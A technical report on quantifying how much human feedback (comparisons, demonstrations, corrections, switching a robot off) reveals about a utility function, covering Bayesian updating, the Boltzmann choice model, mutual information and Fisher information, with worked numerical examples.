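# Measuring how informative feedback is about a utility function

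## Utility functions, feedback and models of the person who answers

Feedback is informative about a utility function to the extent that it narrows down what someone wants. This matters whenever one party has to act for another without fully knowing their preferences, as a household robot does, or a language model replying to strangers. Nobody can write down everything that matters to them about a tidy kitchen or a good answer, so engineers let such systems learn from what people do: which of two replies they pick, how they carry out a task themselves, when they push a robot's arm aside or switch the machine off. Some of these signals rule out far more possibilities than others. Statistics has several ways to measure how much a signal rules out, and the main one is mutual information, the expected reduction in uncertainty from seeing an answer. Each measure requires specifying what is uncertain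 and how a person's answers depend on it.

The *learner* is the agent that is uncertain about a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) and uses feedback to update its beliefs about it. The *feedback giver* is the person whose choices, demonstrations or signals the learner treats as evidence. The learner is meant to act on this utility function, which usually belongs to the feedback giver. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a simple version of this arrangement. A robot proposes an action, a person can allow it or switch the robot off, and the robot can disable the switch. The robot aims for the best result according to the person's utility function, which it does not know. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) analyses the same game and assumes, among other things, that the robot starts out uncertain about human preferences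 and that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

The person who answers may not be the person whose interests count. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, note that the relation between a designer's objectives and an end user's is unclear, and that most systems have several stakeholders. A similar problem can arise with one person. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, considers people who give in to temptation and choose against what they would want on reflection. A learner that takes their choices at face value cannot recover the preferences they had before they were tempted.

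### What a utility function fixes and what it leaves open

Machine learning researchers call a utility function a reward function. This report uses θ for one described by a list of parameters, such as the weights it gives to speed and safety. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) distinguishes ordinal utilities, which record only the order of preference, from interval-valued utilities, which also record the relative distances between options. In its example, a person prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. To find out whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam, one can offer the person a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and vary the odds until they are indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok. If that happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam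 is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary. Amsterdam could instead be 1 and Cardiff 5, which would put Bangkok at 4. This second function is four times the first plus one. In general, any two interval-valued utility functions for the same preferences satisfy u′ = a·u + b, where a > 0, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures do. Different people's utilities also have no common unit, so a learner that pools answers from several people needs a further assumption to put their utilities on one scale.

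The scale of a utility function does not affect the choices of a person who never errs, because the best option stays the best when every utility is multiplied by ten. Real people make mistakes, and they make more of them when the options are close in utility. The scale matters for them because closeness has to be measured in some unit.

### Beliefs before and after an answer

A learner that reasons by Bayes' rule starts with a *prior*, P(θ), a probability for each utility function it considers possible. It also needs a *response model*, P(c | θ), the assumed probability of each possible answer c given a utility function. On seeing an answer it multiplies the two and rescales so that the results add up to one. The result is the *posterior*:

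P(θ | c) = P(c | θ) P(θ) / Σ P(c | θ′) P(θ′), summing over every candidate θ′.

The learner gets all its evidence about the utility function through the response model. If an answer is equally probable under every utility function, the fraction reduces to P(θ) and the learner learns nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that is switched off. If lightning knocks it out, that gives no information about whether its plan was good, but a person who presses the switch does so at least partly because the plan is bad for them.

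A response model that allows for errors takes a side in an old dispute about preference, because it treats the utility function as separate from the choice, so that a choice can fail to match it. Most philosophers and decision theorists also take preference to be a judgement that explains choice. On the "revealed preference" view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as popular among economists, preferences merely represent choices or dispositions to choose, which makes it hard to see how anyone could choose wrongly.

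### Feedback as a choice from a set

How to write down P(c | θ) is fairly clear when someone picks one of two options, but less clear when someone shoves a robot's arm. Jeon, Milli and Dragan propose treating every kind of feedback as a choice and specifying two things. The first is the *choice set*, the options from which the person is assumed to have chosen, whether or not anyone showed them. The second is a grounding function, which maps each option to an outcome. This mapping is necessary because the utility function assigns numbers to outcomes (in robotics usually *trajectories*, whole sequences of states and actions), not to shoves or button presses. They model four common kinds of feedback as follows.

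| Feedback | Choice set | Outcome that each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have carried out | The trajectory itself |
| Correction | Every displacement the person could have given the robot | The robot's trajectory, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Switching off | Switch off, or do nothing | For "off", the trajectory so far and then standing still; for "do nothing", the trajectory the robot was going to complete |

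A learner that takes into account that the person could have done nothing can treat a press of the stop button as a comparison between two trajectories, not just a command. The press shows that the person preferred the halted trajectory. Inaction is also evidence, since a person who leaves the robot running has chosen the other option. In their game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the utility of being off at zero, so the person's decision bears on whether the proposed action has positive or negative utility. They can choose zero because the additive constant in a utility function is arbitrary.

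Jeon and colleagues illustrate the differences on a small grid where a robot walks to a goal past a rug, with unknown weights on reaching the goal, staying off the rug and keeping the rug clean. One comparison between two paths rules out the utility functions on which walking over the rug is good, but doesn't show whether the goal is good, because both paths reach it. A demonstration also rules out those on which the goal is bad, because the person could have wandered elsewhere, and those on which dirtying the rug is good. A correction rules out nearly as much as the demonstration, but not the utility functions on which the goal is bad, since every corrected path still ends there. These results assume a person who makes no mistakes. They also depend on which alternatives the person had, because an answer gives information by showing what the person rejected.

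For a demonstration or a correction, however, nobody observes what the person turned down. The learner's designer has to guess the choice set, and Milli warns that a wrong guess can lead to worse inferences about the utility function. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) objects that treating a demonstration as a choice from a set requires a very large and possibly infinite number of options, which makes the formalism hard to apply directly.

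Researchers have since defined the sets of options differently. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, break a demonstration into a series of choices, one action at a time. They argue that a person cannot select a whole trajectory in advance when chance affects what happens next. They also treat a stop as a choice among all the moments at which the person could have stopped the robot, instead of a choice between stopping and not stopping. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, keep the two-option stop but also reduce the correction to two options, the robot's trajectory and the improved one. *MAVRL* (2026) simulates stops with a hazard rate instead of modeling them as choices. The hazard rate is the chance of stopping at each moment, and it depends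 on the regret built up so far. The same button press therefore has a different probability in different papers, which affects any figure for how much it reveals.

### The Boltzmann response model

The choice set and the mapping still leave open how reliably people pick the better option. Nearly all of this literature uses one formula, with the name of the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, whose distribution for the energies of particles has the same shape:

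P(c | θ) = exp(β u(c)) / Σ exp(β u(c′)), summing over every option c′ in the choice set.

Here u(c) is the utility, under θ, of the outcome that option c stands for, or the expected utility if c could lead to several outcomes. The number β is the *rationality coefficient*. With only two options, a and b, the formula reduces to the logistic curve, which statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons:

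P(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [u(a) − u(b)])).

At β = 0 every option is equally likely, whatever its utility. As β grows without limit, all the probability moves to the best option, or is split evenly among the best options if there is a tie. When a is better than b by one unit, the person picks a with probability 0.62 at β = 0.5, 0.73 at β = 1, 0.88 at β = 2 and 0.99 at β = 5. Some papers use the inverse of this parameter, and in *The Off-Switch Game* β = 0 means a perfectly rational person. In the limit of perfect rationality, Bayes' rule reduces to discarding every utility function under which the chosen option was not among the best, as in the example of the rug.

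Rescaling the utilities changes the formula's predictions, while adding a constant to them does not, because the constant multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount and cancels. With β = 1 and the first set of holiday utilities, Cardiff beats Bangkok by 0.25 and the person picks Cardiff 56% of the time. With the second set, the gap is 1 and the person picks Cardiff 73% of the time, although both sets describe the same preferences. Dividing β by four restores the original prediction. Pitis (2026) points out in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* that talk of the "right" β is vacuous until someone fixes the scale of utility, and that choices of this kind identify only the product of β and the scale.

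Ghosal and colleagues observed that earlier work often left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or used one fixed value for every kind of feedback. A fixed β is still the standard approach when training language models from human comparisons, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026). *MAVRL* uses separate coefficients for comparisons and demonstrations. The form of the model is much less disputed than the value of β. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) concedes that the model misses nuances of human decision-making but defends it for capturing one important regularity, that people make more mistakes when two options are nearly equal in value.

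### Why an exponential

Jeon and colleagues derive the formula from the modest assumption that a person's choices yield, on average, ε less utility than the best option. Many probability distributions over the options have that average. In *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, Jaynes (1957) argued for choosing the distribution with the greatest entropy (a measure of how spread out a distribution is) among those that fit what one knows. That choice is "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information".

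The calculation is short. Write p(c) for the probability of option c. The task is to maximise the entropy −Σ p(c) log p(c) on two conditions, that the probabilities add up to one and that the average utility Σ p(c) u(c) equals the best utility minus ε. With a multiplier λ for the first condition and β for the second, the derivative with respect to each p(c) has to vanish:

−log p(c) − 1 + λ + β u(c) = 0.

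Solving for p(c) gives a constant times exp(β u(c)). The probabilities must add up to one, which fixes the constant and gives the Boltzmann formula. So β is the Lagrange multiplier on the person's average performance. Average utility increases with β unless all the options are equally good, so each shortfall ε corresponds to exactly one β. For two options one unit apart, the shortfall is the probability of picking the worse one. A shortfall of 0.1 gives β = ln 9, about 2.2, and a shortfall of 0.27 gives a β of about 1. At 0.5 the person is guessing and β is zero, while above 0.5 the person favours the worse option and β is negative.

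The derivation covers one choice set at a time. Suppose the same person faces two options that differ by two units in utility and again loses 0.1 on average. The probability of error is now 0.05, and β is about 1.5 instead of 2.2. Using the same β for different questions is therefore an extra empirical assumption that the maximum-entropy argument does not support, and it supports using the same β for both comparisons and demonstrations even less.

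Pitis collects several other arguments for the same formula, including models in which people perceive utilities with Gumbel-distributed noise and models in which attention takes effort. The oldest argument uses the psychologist Duncan Luce's 1959 axiom that the odds between two options do not depend on what other options are available. If those odds also depend only on the difference in utility, and better options are always more likely to be chosen, the exponential formula follows, provided there are at least three options. With only two, the axiom imposes no constraint, so any rising curve is allowed, including the slightly different probit curve produced by normally distributed noise. Luce's axiom therefore gives no reason to prefer the logistic curve for comparisons between two options, the most common kind of feedback in language-model training.

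The axiom faces a more serious objection when there are many options. Pitis imagines eleven replies of equal value, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The Boltzmann formula gives the ten paraphrases a combined probability of 91% and the distinct reply 9%, only because it treats each paraphrase as a separate option. Pitis is writing about how to design agents, but the arithmetic is the same when the formula describes a person. Demonstrations are especially vulnerable to this problem because their choice sets contain many nearly identical trajectories. One remedy from economics, the nested logit model, groups similar options and applies the formula within each group and then between groups.

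### One update in numbers

Take a learner with two candidate utility functions and a prior of 0.5 on each. According to the first, option a is better than option b by 1. According to the second, it is worse by 1. The learner assumes β = 1, asks the person to choose, and the person picks a. Under the first function that answer had probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73, and under the second 0.27. Bayes' rule gives

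P(first | a) = 0.5 × 0.73 / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73.

The odds have gone from even to about 2.7 to 1. A second, independent choice of a would multiply them by 2.7 again and raise the probability to 0.88, while a choice of b would return it to 0.5. If the learner had assumed β = 3, the single answer would have raised the probability to 0.95, and with β = 0 the probability would not have changed.

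Noise can make a choice informative even when the two functions agree about which option is better. Suppose the first puts a ahead by 1 and the second puts it ahead by 3, again with β = 1. A choice of a now has probability 0.73 under the first and 0.95 under the second, so the learner's probability for the second rises from 0.5 to 0.57. A perfect maximiser would pick a in either case, so its choice would give the learner no information. People choose the worse option more often when the difference in utility is small, so the consistency of their choices is evidence of how strong their preference is.

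To combine several answers, of the same or different kinds, the learner multiplies their probabilities, each computed with its own choice set and β. This is correct only if the answers are independent given the utility function. Jeon and colleagues note that this condition fails when a person switches a robot off but could have nudged it instead, because the learner can also learn from the decision not to nudge. They propose modelling the choice of feedback type as another Boltzmann choice with its own coefficient.

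## Mutual information between feedback and a utility function

Bayes' rule gives a learner's beliefs after an answer arrives. To decide which question to ask, or whether to ask for a comparison or a demonstration, the learner needs a figure it can compute before the answer arrives. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, derived one from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which deals with how much of a signal gets through a noisy channel. *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010) explains that Lindley treated the unknown parameter as the signal and the data as the channel. With feedback, the signal is the utility function and the output is the person's answer. Statisticians call Lindley's measure *expected information gain*, which is the same quantity as mutual information.

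Lindley had in mind experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". A learner that has to act may care more about how much its decisions improve, which is a different quantity. But it may not know which decisions it will face. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) gives this as one reason for measuring information instead.

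### Entropy and its expected drop

Shannon measured uncertainty by *entropy*:

H(θ) = −Σ P(θ) log₂ P(θ), summing over the candidate utility functions.

Entropy is measured in bits and is 0 when the learner is certain of the utility function. Two equally likely candidates give 1 bit, and eight give 3 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to single out one of eight. Entropy is lower when the candidates are not equally likely. For two candidates with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.47 bits.

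Mutual information is the amount by which the learner expects its entropy to fall:

I(θ; C) = H(θ) − Σ P(c) H(θ | c), summing over the possible answers.

C is the not-yet-observed answer, and H(θ | c) is the entropy of the posterior after a particular answer c. P(c) is the probability the learner assigns to c beforehand, which is the average of P(c | θ) over its prior.

The learner in the earlier example has one candidate utility function that favours a by 1, one that favours b by 1, an even prior and β = 1. The prior has an entropy of 1 bit. Whichever option the person picks, the learner ends up with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, which have an entropy of 0.84 bits. One answer therefore provides about 0.16 bits of information.

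### Change of belief and the log score

Another way to measure what an answer does is to ask how far it moves the learner's beliefs. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from prior to posterior is

D(c) = Σ P(θ | c) log₂ [P(θ | c) / P(θ)], summing over θ.

D(c) is zero if the answer leaves the beliefs unchanged and positive otherwise. Its average over the answers equals the expected drop in entropy. Multiplying D(c) by P(c), summing over the answers and splitting the logarithm gives two terms. The term with log P(θ | c) is minus the expected entropy of the posterior. The term with log P(θ) is H(θ), because P(c) P(θ | c) summed over c is P(θ). Ghosal and colleagues use this version when a robot has to choose what kind of feedback to request.

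The two measures can differ for a single answer, even in sign. Suppose the learner starts with probability 0.9 on the function that favours a and 0.1 on the one that favours b, with β still at 1.

| | Person picks a | Person picks b |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this answer | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Learner's probability that a is better, afterwards | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Entropy afterwards (0.47 bits before) | 0.24 | 0.78 |
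| Drop in entropy | 0.23 | −0.31 |
| Divergence from prior to posterior | 0.04 | 0.11 |

If the person picks b, the learner becomes less certain than before, but its beliefs move further than if the person picks a. The last two rows both average 0.06 bits when weighted by the probabilities of the answers. This agreement is special to Shannon's entropy. Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that it does not hold in general for alternatives such as Rényi's measures.

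Mutual information is also the expected gain in a learner's score from asking before it reports. The learner reports a probability for each utility function, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one. With the even prior, it scores log₂ 0.5 = −1 if it reports before asking. If it asks first, the answer points to the true function 73% of the time, and the score is log₂ 0.73 = −0.45. The other 27% of the time, the score is log₂ 0.27 = −1.89. The average is −0.84, a gain of 0.16. Ebrahimi and colleagues credit the statistician José Bernardo with showing in 1979 that Lindley's measure is the expected value of a logarithmic utility for reporting a distribution. A learner with this utility does best by reporting its posterior.

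Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) graded simulated learners this way in *Human irrationality*. They used small worlds with 64 candidate utility functions and measured the expected log loss of the posterior, which equals the prior entropy minus the mutual information. A learner that starts with equal probabilities for all 64 candidates can gain at most 6 bits.

### Computing it from the response model

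All of these definitions refer to the posterior, which is often the hardest thing to compute. Bayes' rule offers a way round it, because P(θ | c) / P(θ) is the same ratio as P(c | θ) / P(c). Putting this into the divergence gives the form that people use in practice:

I(θ; C) = Σ P(θ) Σ P(c | θ) log₂ [P(c | θ) / P(c)], summing over θ and over the possible answers.

The mutual information is the average, over utility functions and answers, of the base-2 log of the ratio of the answer's probability under θ to its overall probability. In the example with the even prior, each answer has an overall probability of 0.5. The person picks the better option with probability 0.73, which gives a log of 0.55, and the worse option with probability 0.27, which gives a log of −0.89. The average is 0.73 × 0.55 − 0.27 × 0.89, or 0.16 bits again.

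Splitting this logarithm gives a version in terms of the entropy of the answer:

I(θ; C) = H(C) − Σ P(θ) H(C | θ).

H(C) measures how unsure the learner is about what the person will say. H(C | θ) measures how unsure it would still be if it knew the utility function. Houlsby and colleagues stress that the rearranged definition requires only the learner's current beliefs. With the original definition, a learner weighing 1,000 questions with two possible answers each would need 2,000 posteriors. The entropies are also easy to compute, even if θ has thousands of dimensions, because they are for a choice between two options. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) starts from the same formula but solves for the best comparison directly instead of scoring a long list of them.

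### Why an unpredictable answer can be uninformative

The question with the least predictable answer may reveal little about the utility function. In the example with the even prior, the answer has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two options, but only 0.16 bits of this concern the utility function. The remaining 0.84 bits are noise in the person's choice, which would be there even if the learner already knew what the person wanted. At β = 0, the answer is a coin toss under both utility functions, so it still has an entropy of 1 bit but carries no information about which function is correct.

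Offering someone two identical options has the same effect at any finite β, and nearly identical options are almost as bad. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) gives the example of a robot that must learn how fast to reach for a plate, when the ideal speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second. To halve the range, the robot might ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A correct answer would rule out half of the possibilities, but the person can hardly tell the two speeds apart. Suppose utility falls by one for every metre per second away from the ideal speed, and β = 1. The answer to "4.9 or 5.1?" then carries about 0.007 bits of information and the answer to "2.5 or 7.5?" about 0.74 bits, although both answers have an entropy of 1 bit.

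Subtracting H(C | θ) steers the learner towards questions whose answers it cannot predict but the person can give confidently. Houlsby and colleagues describe these as questions on which the learner's hypotheses make confident predictions that conflict the most. They also explain that answer entropy alone is enough when the noise is the same for every question, as in some regression problems, because the subtracted term is then constant and does not change the ranking of questions. Under the Boltzmann model, the term varies with the utility gap, so a learner that ignores it keeps asking about near-ties.

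In simulations and a user study in 2019, Bıyık and colleagues found that robots learned faster when they chose questions by mutual information than when they chose questions to rule out as many hypotheses as possible, and that people found the mutual information questions easier to answer. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) still describes the method as the state of the art for utility functions with few parameters.

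### Bounds, and what successive answers add

Mutual information is never negative, since it is an average of divergences. One answer can leave the learner less certain, as in the table, but the learner's expected uncertainty after an answer is never higher than its uncertainty before.

The answer-entropy formula also implies that the information cannot exceed H(C), which is at most log₂ k for a choice among k options. A comparison between two options therefore gives at most 1 bit, which Zhou and Biyik cite as the reason learning from comparisons can take thousands of questions. A choice gives the full log₂ k bits only if every candidate utility function determines the answer and all options are equally likely overall. The information also cannot exceed the prior entropy of the utility function. If a person picks a demonstration from a million trajectories, log₂ k is about 20 bits, but a learner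 undecided between only two utility functions can gain at most 1 bit.

Information from successive answers adds up according to the *chain rule*:

I(θ; C₁, C₂) = I(θ; C₁) + I(θ; C₂ | C₁).

The last term is the information the second answer is expected to add once the learner has the first. Suppose the learner with the even prior asks its question twice and the person's errors are independent. The answers agree 61% of the time and cancel out when they disagree. Together they carry 0.29 bits. The second adds 0.13 of these, less than the first, because the two answers overlap in what they reveal.

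How much the information in two answers overlaps depends on why people err. If the person remembers the first answer and repeats it, the second adds nothing. The second also adds nothing if the person never errs, because the first is already certain to be correct. If the errors are only partly shared, the second answer adds some information, but less than it would if the errors were independent. Ebrahimi and colleagues analyze this for normally distributed measurements that are all equally correlated. The stronger the correlation, the less a sample reveals about the mean, and the larger the sample must be to provide the same information.

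Finding the most informative set of questions is computationally intractable in general, so learners usually pick one question at a time, choosing whichever is most informative given the answers so far. For questions from a finite list, and ignoring sampling errors, Bıyık and colleagues prove that this greedy method reaches a fraction 1 − ε of the best possible information if it asks log(1/ε) times as many questions. Reaching 95% takes about three times as many. The proof relies on diminishing returns, which independent errors guarantee.

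Processing a person's answers cannot add information about the utility function, a result called the *data-processing inequality*. Some summaries keep all the information in the answers. If the learner asks the same question several times, it can record only the number of times the person chose a, because the order of the answers doesn't affect the posterior. Other summaries lose information. A learner that keeps only the last of two answers has 0.16 bits instead of 0.29.

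The expected drop in entropy does not depend on the units of θ, although the entropy of a continuous quantity does. For example, a speed equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10 metres per second has an entropy of log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, but the same speed in centimetres per second has 10.0 bits. The expected drop also stays the same if the learner works with the logarithm of the speed, or any other one-to-one relabelling, because P(c | θ) and P(c) do not change.

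### Dependence on the prior

The same question to the same person carried 0.16 bits when the learner's prior was 0.5 and 0.06 bits when it was 0.9. At a prior of 1 it would carry none. Since the figure depends on both the question and the prior, it makes little sense to say that comparisons "contain" a certain number of bits without giving the prior. Lindley could rank only some pairs of experiments without reference to a prior.

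The prior also determines where the expected gain comes from. For the learner that is 90% sure that a is better, an answer improves the log score by an average of 0.007 bits if a is better and 0.52 bits if it is not. The figure of 0.06 is the weighted average of the two, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% chance that the learner is wrong. An overconfident learner will therefore underestimate what it could learn by asking.

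### Which variable to count

Mutual information is measured with respect to some variable, and the parameters of a utility function may not be the most useful choice. In the earlier example, where one candidate utility function puts option a ahead by 1 and the other by 3, the person's choice carries 0.07 bits about which candidate is right but none about which option is better, because both candidates rank a higher. The 0.07 bits are useful only if the learner will need to know the size of the gap, for instance to weigh a against a risk.

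Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, argue that learners often waste questions in this way, since many settings of the parameters lead to the same behaviour. They also point out that a parameter that matters only in a few rare situations affects the entropy as much as one that matters everywhere. They instead choose a measure of how well two utility functions agree, such as whether they rank trajectories alike. The learner then picks the question after which two functions drawn from its posterior should agree best. Ordinary mutual information is the special case where the measure of agreement is the log of the posterior probability. In their experiments, this approach beat mutual information about the parameters by up to 85% at learning utility functions that carry over to a new setting.

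*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws the same distinction for a learner that asks an expert for demonstrations from chosen starting points. A learner seeking information about the utility function may ask how good or bad certain states are even though it already knows to avoid them. Those questions are unnecessary if the aim is a policy that performs well. The paper keeps both versions because a researcher studying human preferences or animal behaviour may want the utility function for its own sake.

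Feedback can also be used to predict what the person will say next. In the example with the even prior, one answer gives 0.16 bits about the utility function but only 0.03 bits about the person's next answer to the same question, because the next answer is also noisy. Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that when observations are independent given the parameter, information about a future observation cannot exceed information about the parameter. For several common statistical models, they find that the information about a future observation is a small fraction of the information about the parameter, and that the gap between them widens as the sample grows.

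The answer can also depend on other unknowns that are not of interest. Houlsby and colleagues average the response model over these *nuisance parameters* before computing any entropy, so the result measures only information about the parameters of interest. The rationality coefficient is an obvious candidate for this treatment.

Some measures of the information in feedback do not involve the utility function. *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* (Just, Jin and colleagues, 2024) adds machine-written explanations to comparisons of language-model replies and analyses the mutual information between the explanation and the person's choice, given the two replies. An explanation could score highly by making the choice easy to predict without giving a learner any more information about the person's other preferences.

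### Dependence on the response model

Every term in the formula comes from the response model or the prior, so the learner can compute the information without consulting anyone, but the result is only as accurate as those assumptions. A learner with the even prior that assumed β = 3 instead of 1 would calculate 0.72 bits for the same answer from the same person. The learner couldn't tell from the calculation which figure was closer to the truth. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) say in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* that this dependence is arguably unavoidable, since the learner is reasoning about data it has not yet collected. They add that simpler rules of thumb may work better when nobody can build an accurate model.

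*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) changes the assumption from one question to the next. The robot sets the rationality coefficients for each comparison according to which features it expects the person to attend to, then looks for the most informative comparison. The same pair of trajectories can therefore be more or less informative depending on what the robot expects.

### Estimating it when θ has many dimensions

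The sums can be done by hand with two candidate utility functions, but a robot's utility function may have a dozen continuous weights, and a language model's reward network has millions or billions. The usual solution for comparisons is to draw M samples of θ from the learner's current beliefs and replace the sum over θ with an average over the samples. P(c) becomes the average of P(c | θ) over the same samples. Bıyık and colleagues compute the information this way, and the estimate approaches the true value as M grows. Estimating the entropy of the beliefs directly is difficult. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025) estimate it to track their robot's progress. They smooth the samples into a density and sum over a grid, but the number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of weights.

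For a neural network, the hard part is drawing samples from the posterior. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) used two common shortcuts, training several networks separately and randomly switching off parts of a single one, and treated the variants as posterior samples. Zhou and Biyik object that training many networks takes too much computation and that random switching-off approximates the posterior poorly. Their method first trains a network in the ordinary way on a small set of comparisons and records the main directions in which its weights move. It then updates a bell-shaped distribution over positions along those directions after each answer, so drawing new samples takes very little computation. On simulated control tasks, it matched or beat four other Bayesian methods in the number of answers needed and in how well its probabilities fitted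 the results, and it ran much faster.

Demonstrations and corrections have too many possible answers to list, so the learner has to sample answers as well as θ, and estimate P(c) separately for each sampled answer. This *nested Monte Carlo* method uses N sampled answers and M samples of θ for each, so the computation grows with N × M. The estimate is too high on average, because the logarithm of a noisy average tends to fall below the logarithm of the true value, and P(c) is in the denominator. Tsilifis, Ghanem and Hajali (2015), in *Efficient Bayesian experimentation using an expected information gain lower bound*, note that this bias shrinks only in proportion to 1/M. Rainforth and colleagues report that for most problems the mean squared error falls no faster than the amount of computation to the power −2/3. Halving the typical error therefore takes eight times as much computation, compared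 with four times for an ordinary average.

Rainforth and colleagues describe estimators that remove the bias by combining estimates that use different numbers of samples. The learner can instead settle for a lower bound by including the θ that generated the answer among the samples used to estimate P(c), which makes the result too low on average instead of too high. With M other samples, though, the ratio inside the logarithm can never exceed M + 1, so an estimate of 10 bits requires at least 1,023 of them. *Bayesian Experimental Design via Score Matching* (Phillips, Kerrigan and Rainforth, 2026) deals with learners that train a network in advance to choose all their questions. Such training normally repeats the nested calculation at every step. Its method instead trains a separate network once to approximate the difficult part of the gradient, then reuses it to train any number of question-choosing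 networks. With the same total budget, the method was competitive with existing ones.

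## Precision, excluded volume and identifiability as other measures

Mutual information measures the effect of an answer on all of a learner's beliefs as a single number. Other measures are narrower, such as how precisely answers determine each weight in a utility function, how many candidate utility functions they exclude, or what would remain unknown however many answers the learner collected. Some of these measures need no prior. They can rank two questions differently from mutual information and from one another.

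### Fisher information for one comparison

Fisher information measures how sharply the probability of the data changes with a small change in a parameter. If the change hardly affects how a person would answer, the answers cannot fix the parameter precisely. The definition is

F(θ) = Σ P(c | θ) [d log P(c | θ) / dθ]², summing over the possible answers, with natural logarithms.

The Fisher information F in one answer sets a limit on precision called the Cramér–Rao bound. No unbiased estimate from n independent answers can have a variance below 1/(nF), and the variance of the usual maximum-likelihood estimate approaches this limit as n grows.

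For a comparison between options a and b, let the parameter be the utility gap Δ = u(a) − u(b), and suppose the learner knows β. The person picks a with probability q = 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)). The derivative of q with respect to Δ is βq(1 − q), so the derivative of log q is β(1 − q) and that of log(1 − q) is −βq. Squaring these and weighting each by the probability of its answer gives

F(Δ) = q · β²(1 − q)² + (1 − q) · β²q² = β² q(1 − q).

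The Fisher information from one comparison is at most β²/4, because q(1 − q) is at most 1/4. With a gap of 1 and β = 1, it is 0.197. A hundred answers then give a standard error of about 0.23 on the gap, and getting the standard error down to 0.1 takes about 510 answers.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, lets β vary from question to question with how much attention the person pays to the difference that matters. When attention is low, telling a gap of δ from a gap of −δ takes on the order of 1/(β²δ²) answers, so halving β quadruples the number. Xing points out that people may split evenly between two options because the options are equally good or because the difference is hard to notice. The Fisher information differs greatly between these two cases. At q close to 0.5, it is 0.25 if β = 1 but 0.0025 if β = 0.1, so the learner needs a hundred times as many answers for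 the same precision when β = 0.1. If β is unknown, answers to a single question cannot distinguish the two cases.

### Several features and the determinant criterion

Most robots in this literature have a utility function that is a weighted sum of features, such as speed and distance from obstacles. Write w for the list of weights and x for the difference between the features of a and those of b. The utility gap is then w·x, and the Fisher information becomes a matrix:

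F(w) = β² q(1 − q) x xᵀ.

The entry in row i and column j of the Fisher information matrix for one comparison is β² q(1 − q) xᵢxⱼ. If the two options are identical, x is zero and so is the matrix. The matrices of independent comparisons add up, and the inverse of their sum approximates the covariance of the estimated weights when there are many answers. A single comparison gives information only about the combination of weights that determines the difference in utility between its two options. Estimating d weights therefore takes at least d comparisons with linearly independent vectors x.

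In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) use this formula to choose which pairs of language-model replies people should compare. They read it as a balance between making the options' features very different and keeping the outcome from being too predictable, just as we learn little about either player from a game between a chess champion and a beginner. With a single weight, the best balance can be calculated exactly. If the options differ by s on the only feature, the Fisher information is β²s²q(1 − q), which peaks when βws is about 2.4. If the designer is free to choose s, the best question for precision is therefore one where the person picks the better option 92% of the time, which is well away from a tie.

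To rank questions about several weights, the learner has to reduce the matrix F to one number. The most common choice is its determinant, because the volume of the region of plausible weights around the estimate is proportional to 1/√det F. Statisticians call this criterion *D-optimality*. The determinant is zero until the learner has asked about d different directions, so Bayesian versions first add the prior's precision matrix.

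The volume can be small even when one weight is poorly known. Suppose one set of questions gives two weights precisions of 100 and 1, and another gives both a precision of 9. The determinants are 100 and 81, so the determinant criterion favours the first set, even though that set leaves one weight with a standard error of 1 instead of 0.33. *E-optimality* maximises the precision of the worst-known direction, so it favours the second set. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) contrasts the two criteria for questions about lotteries.

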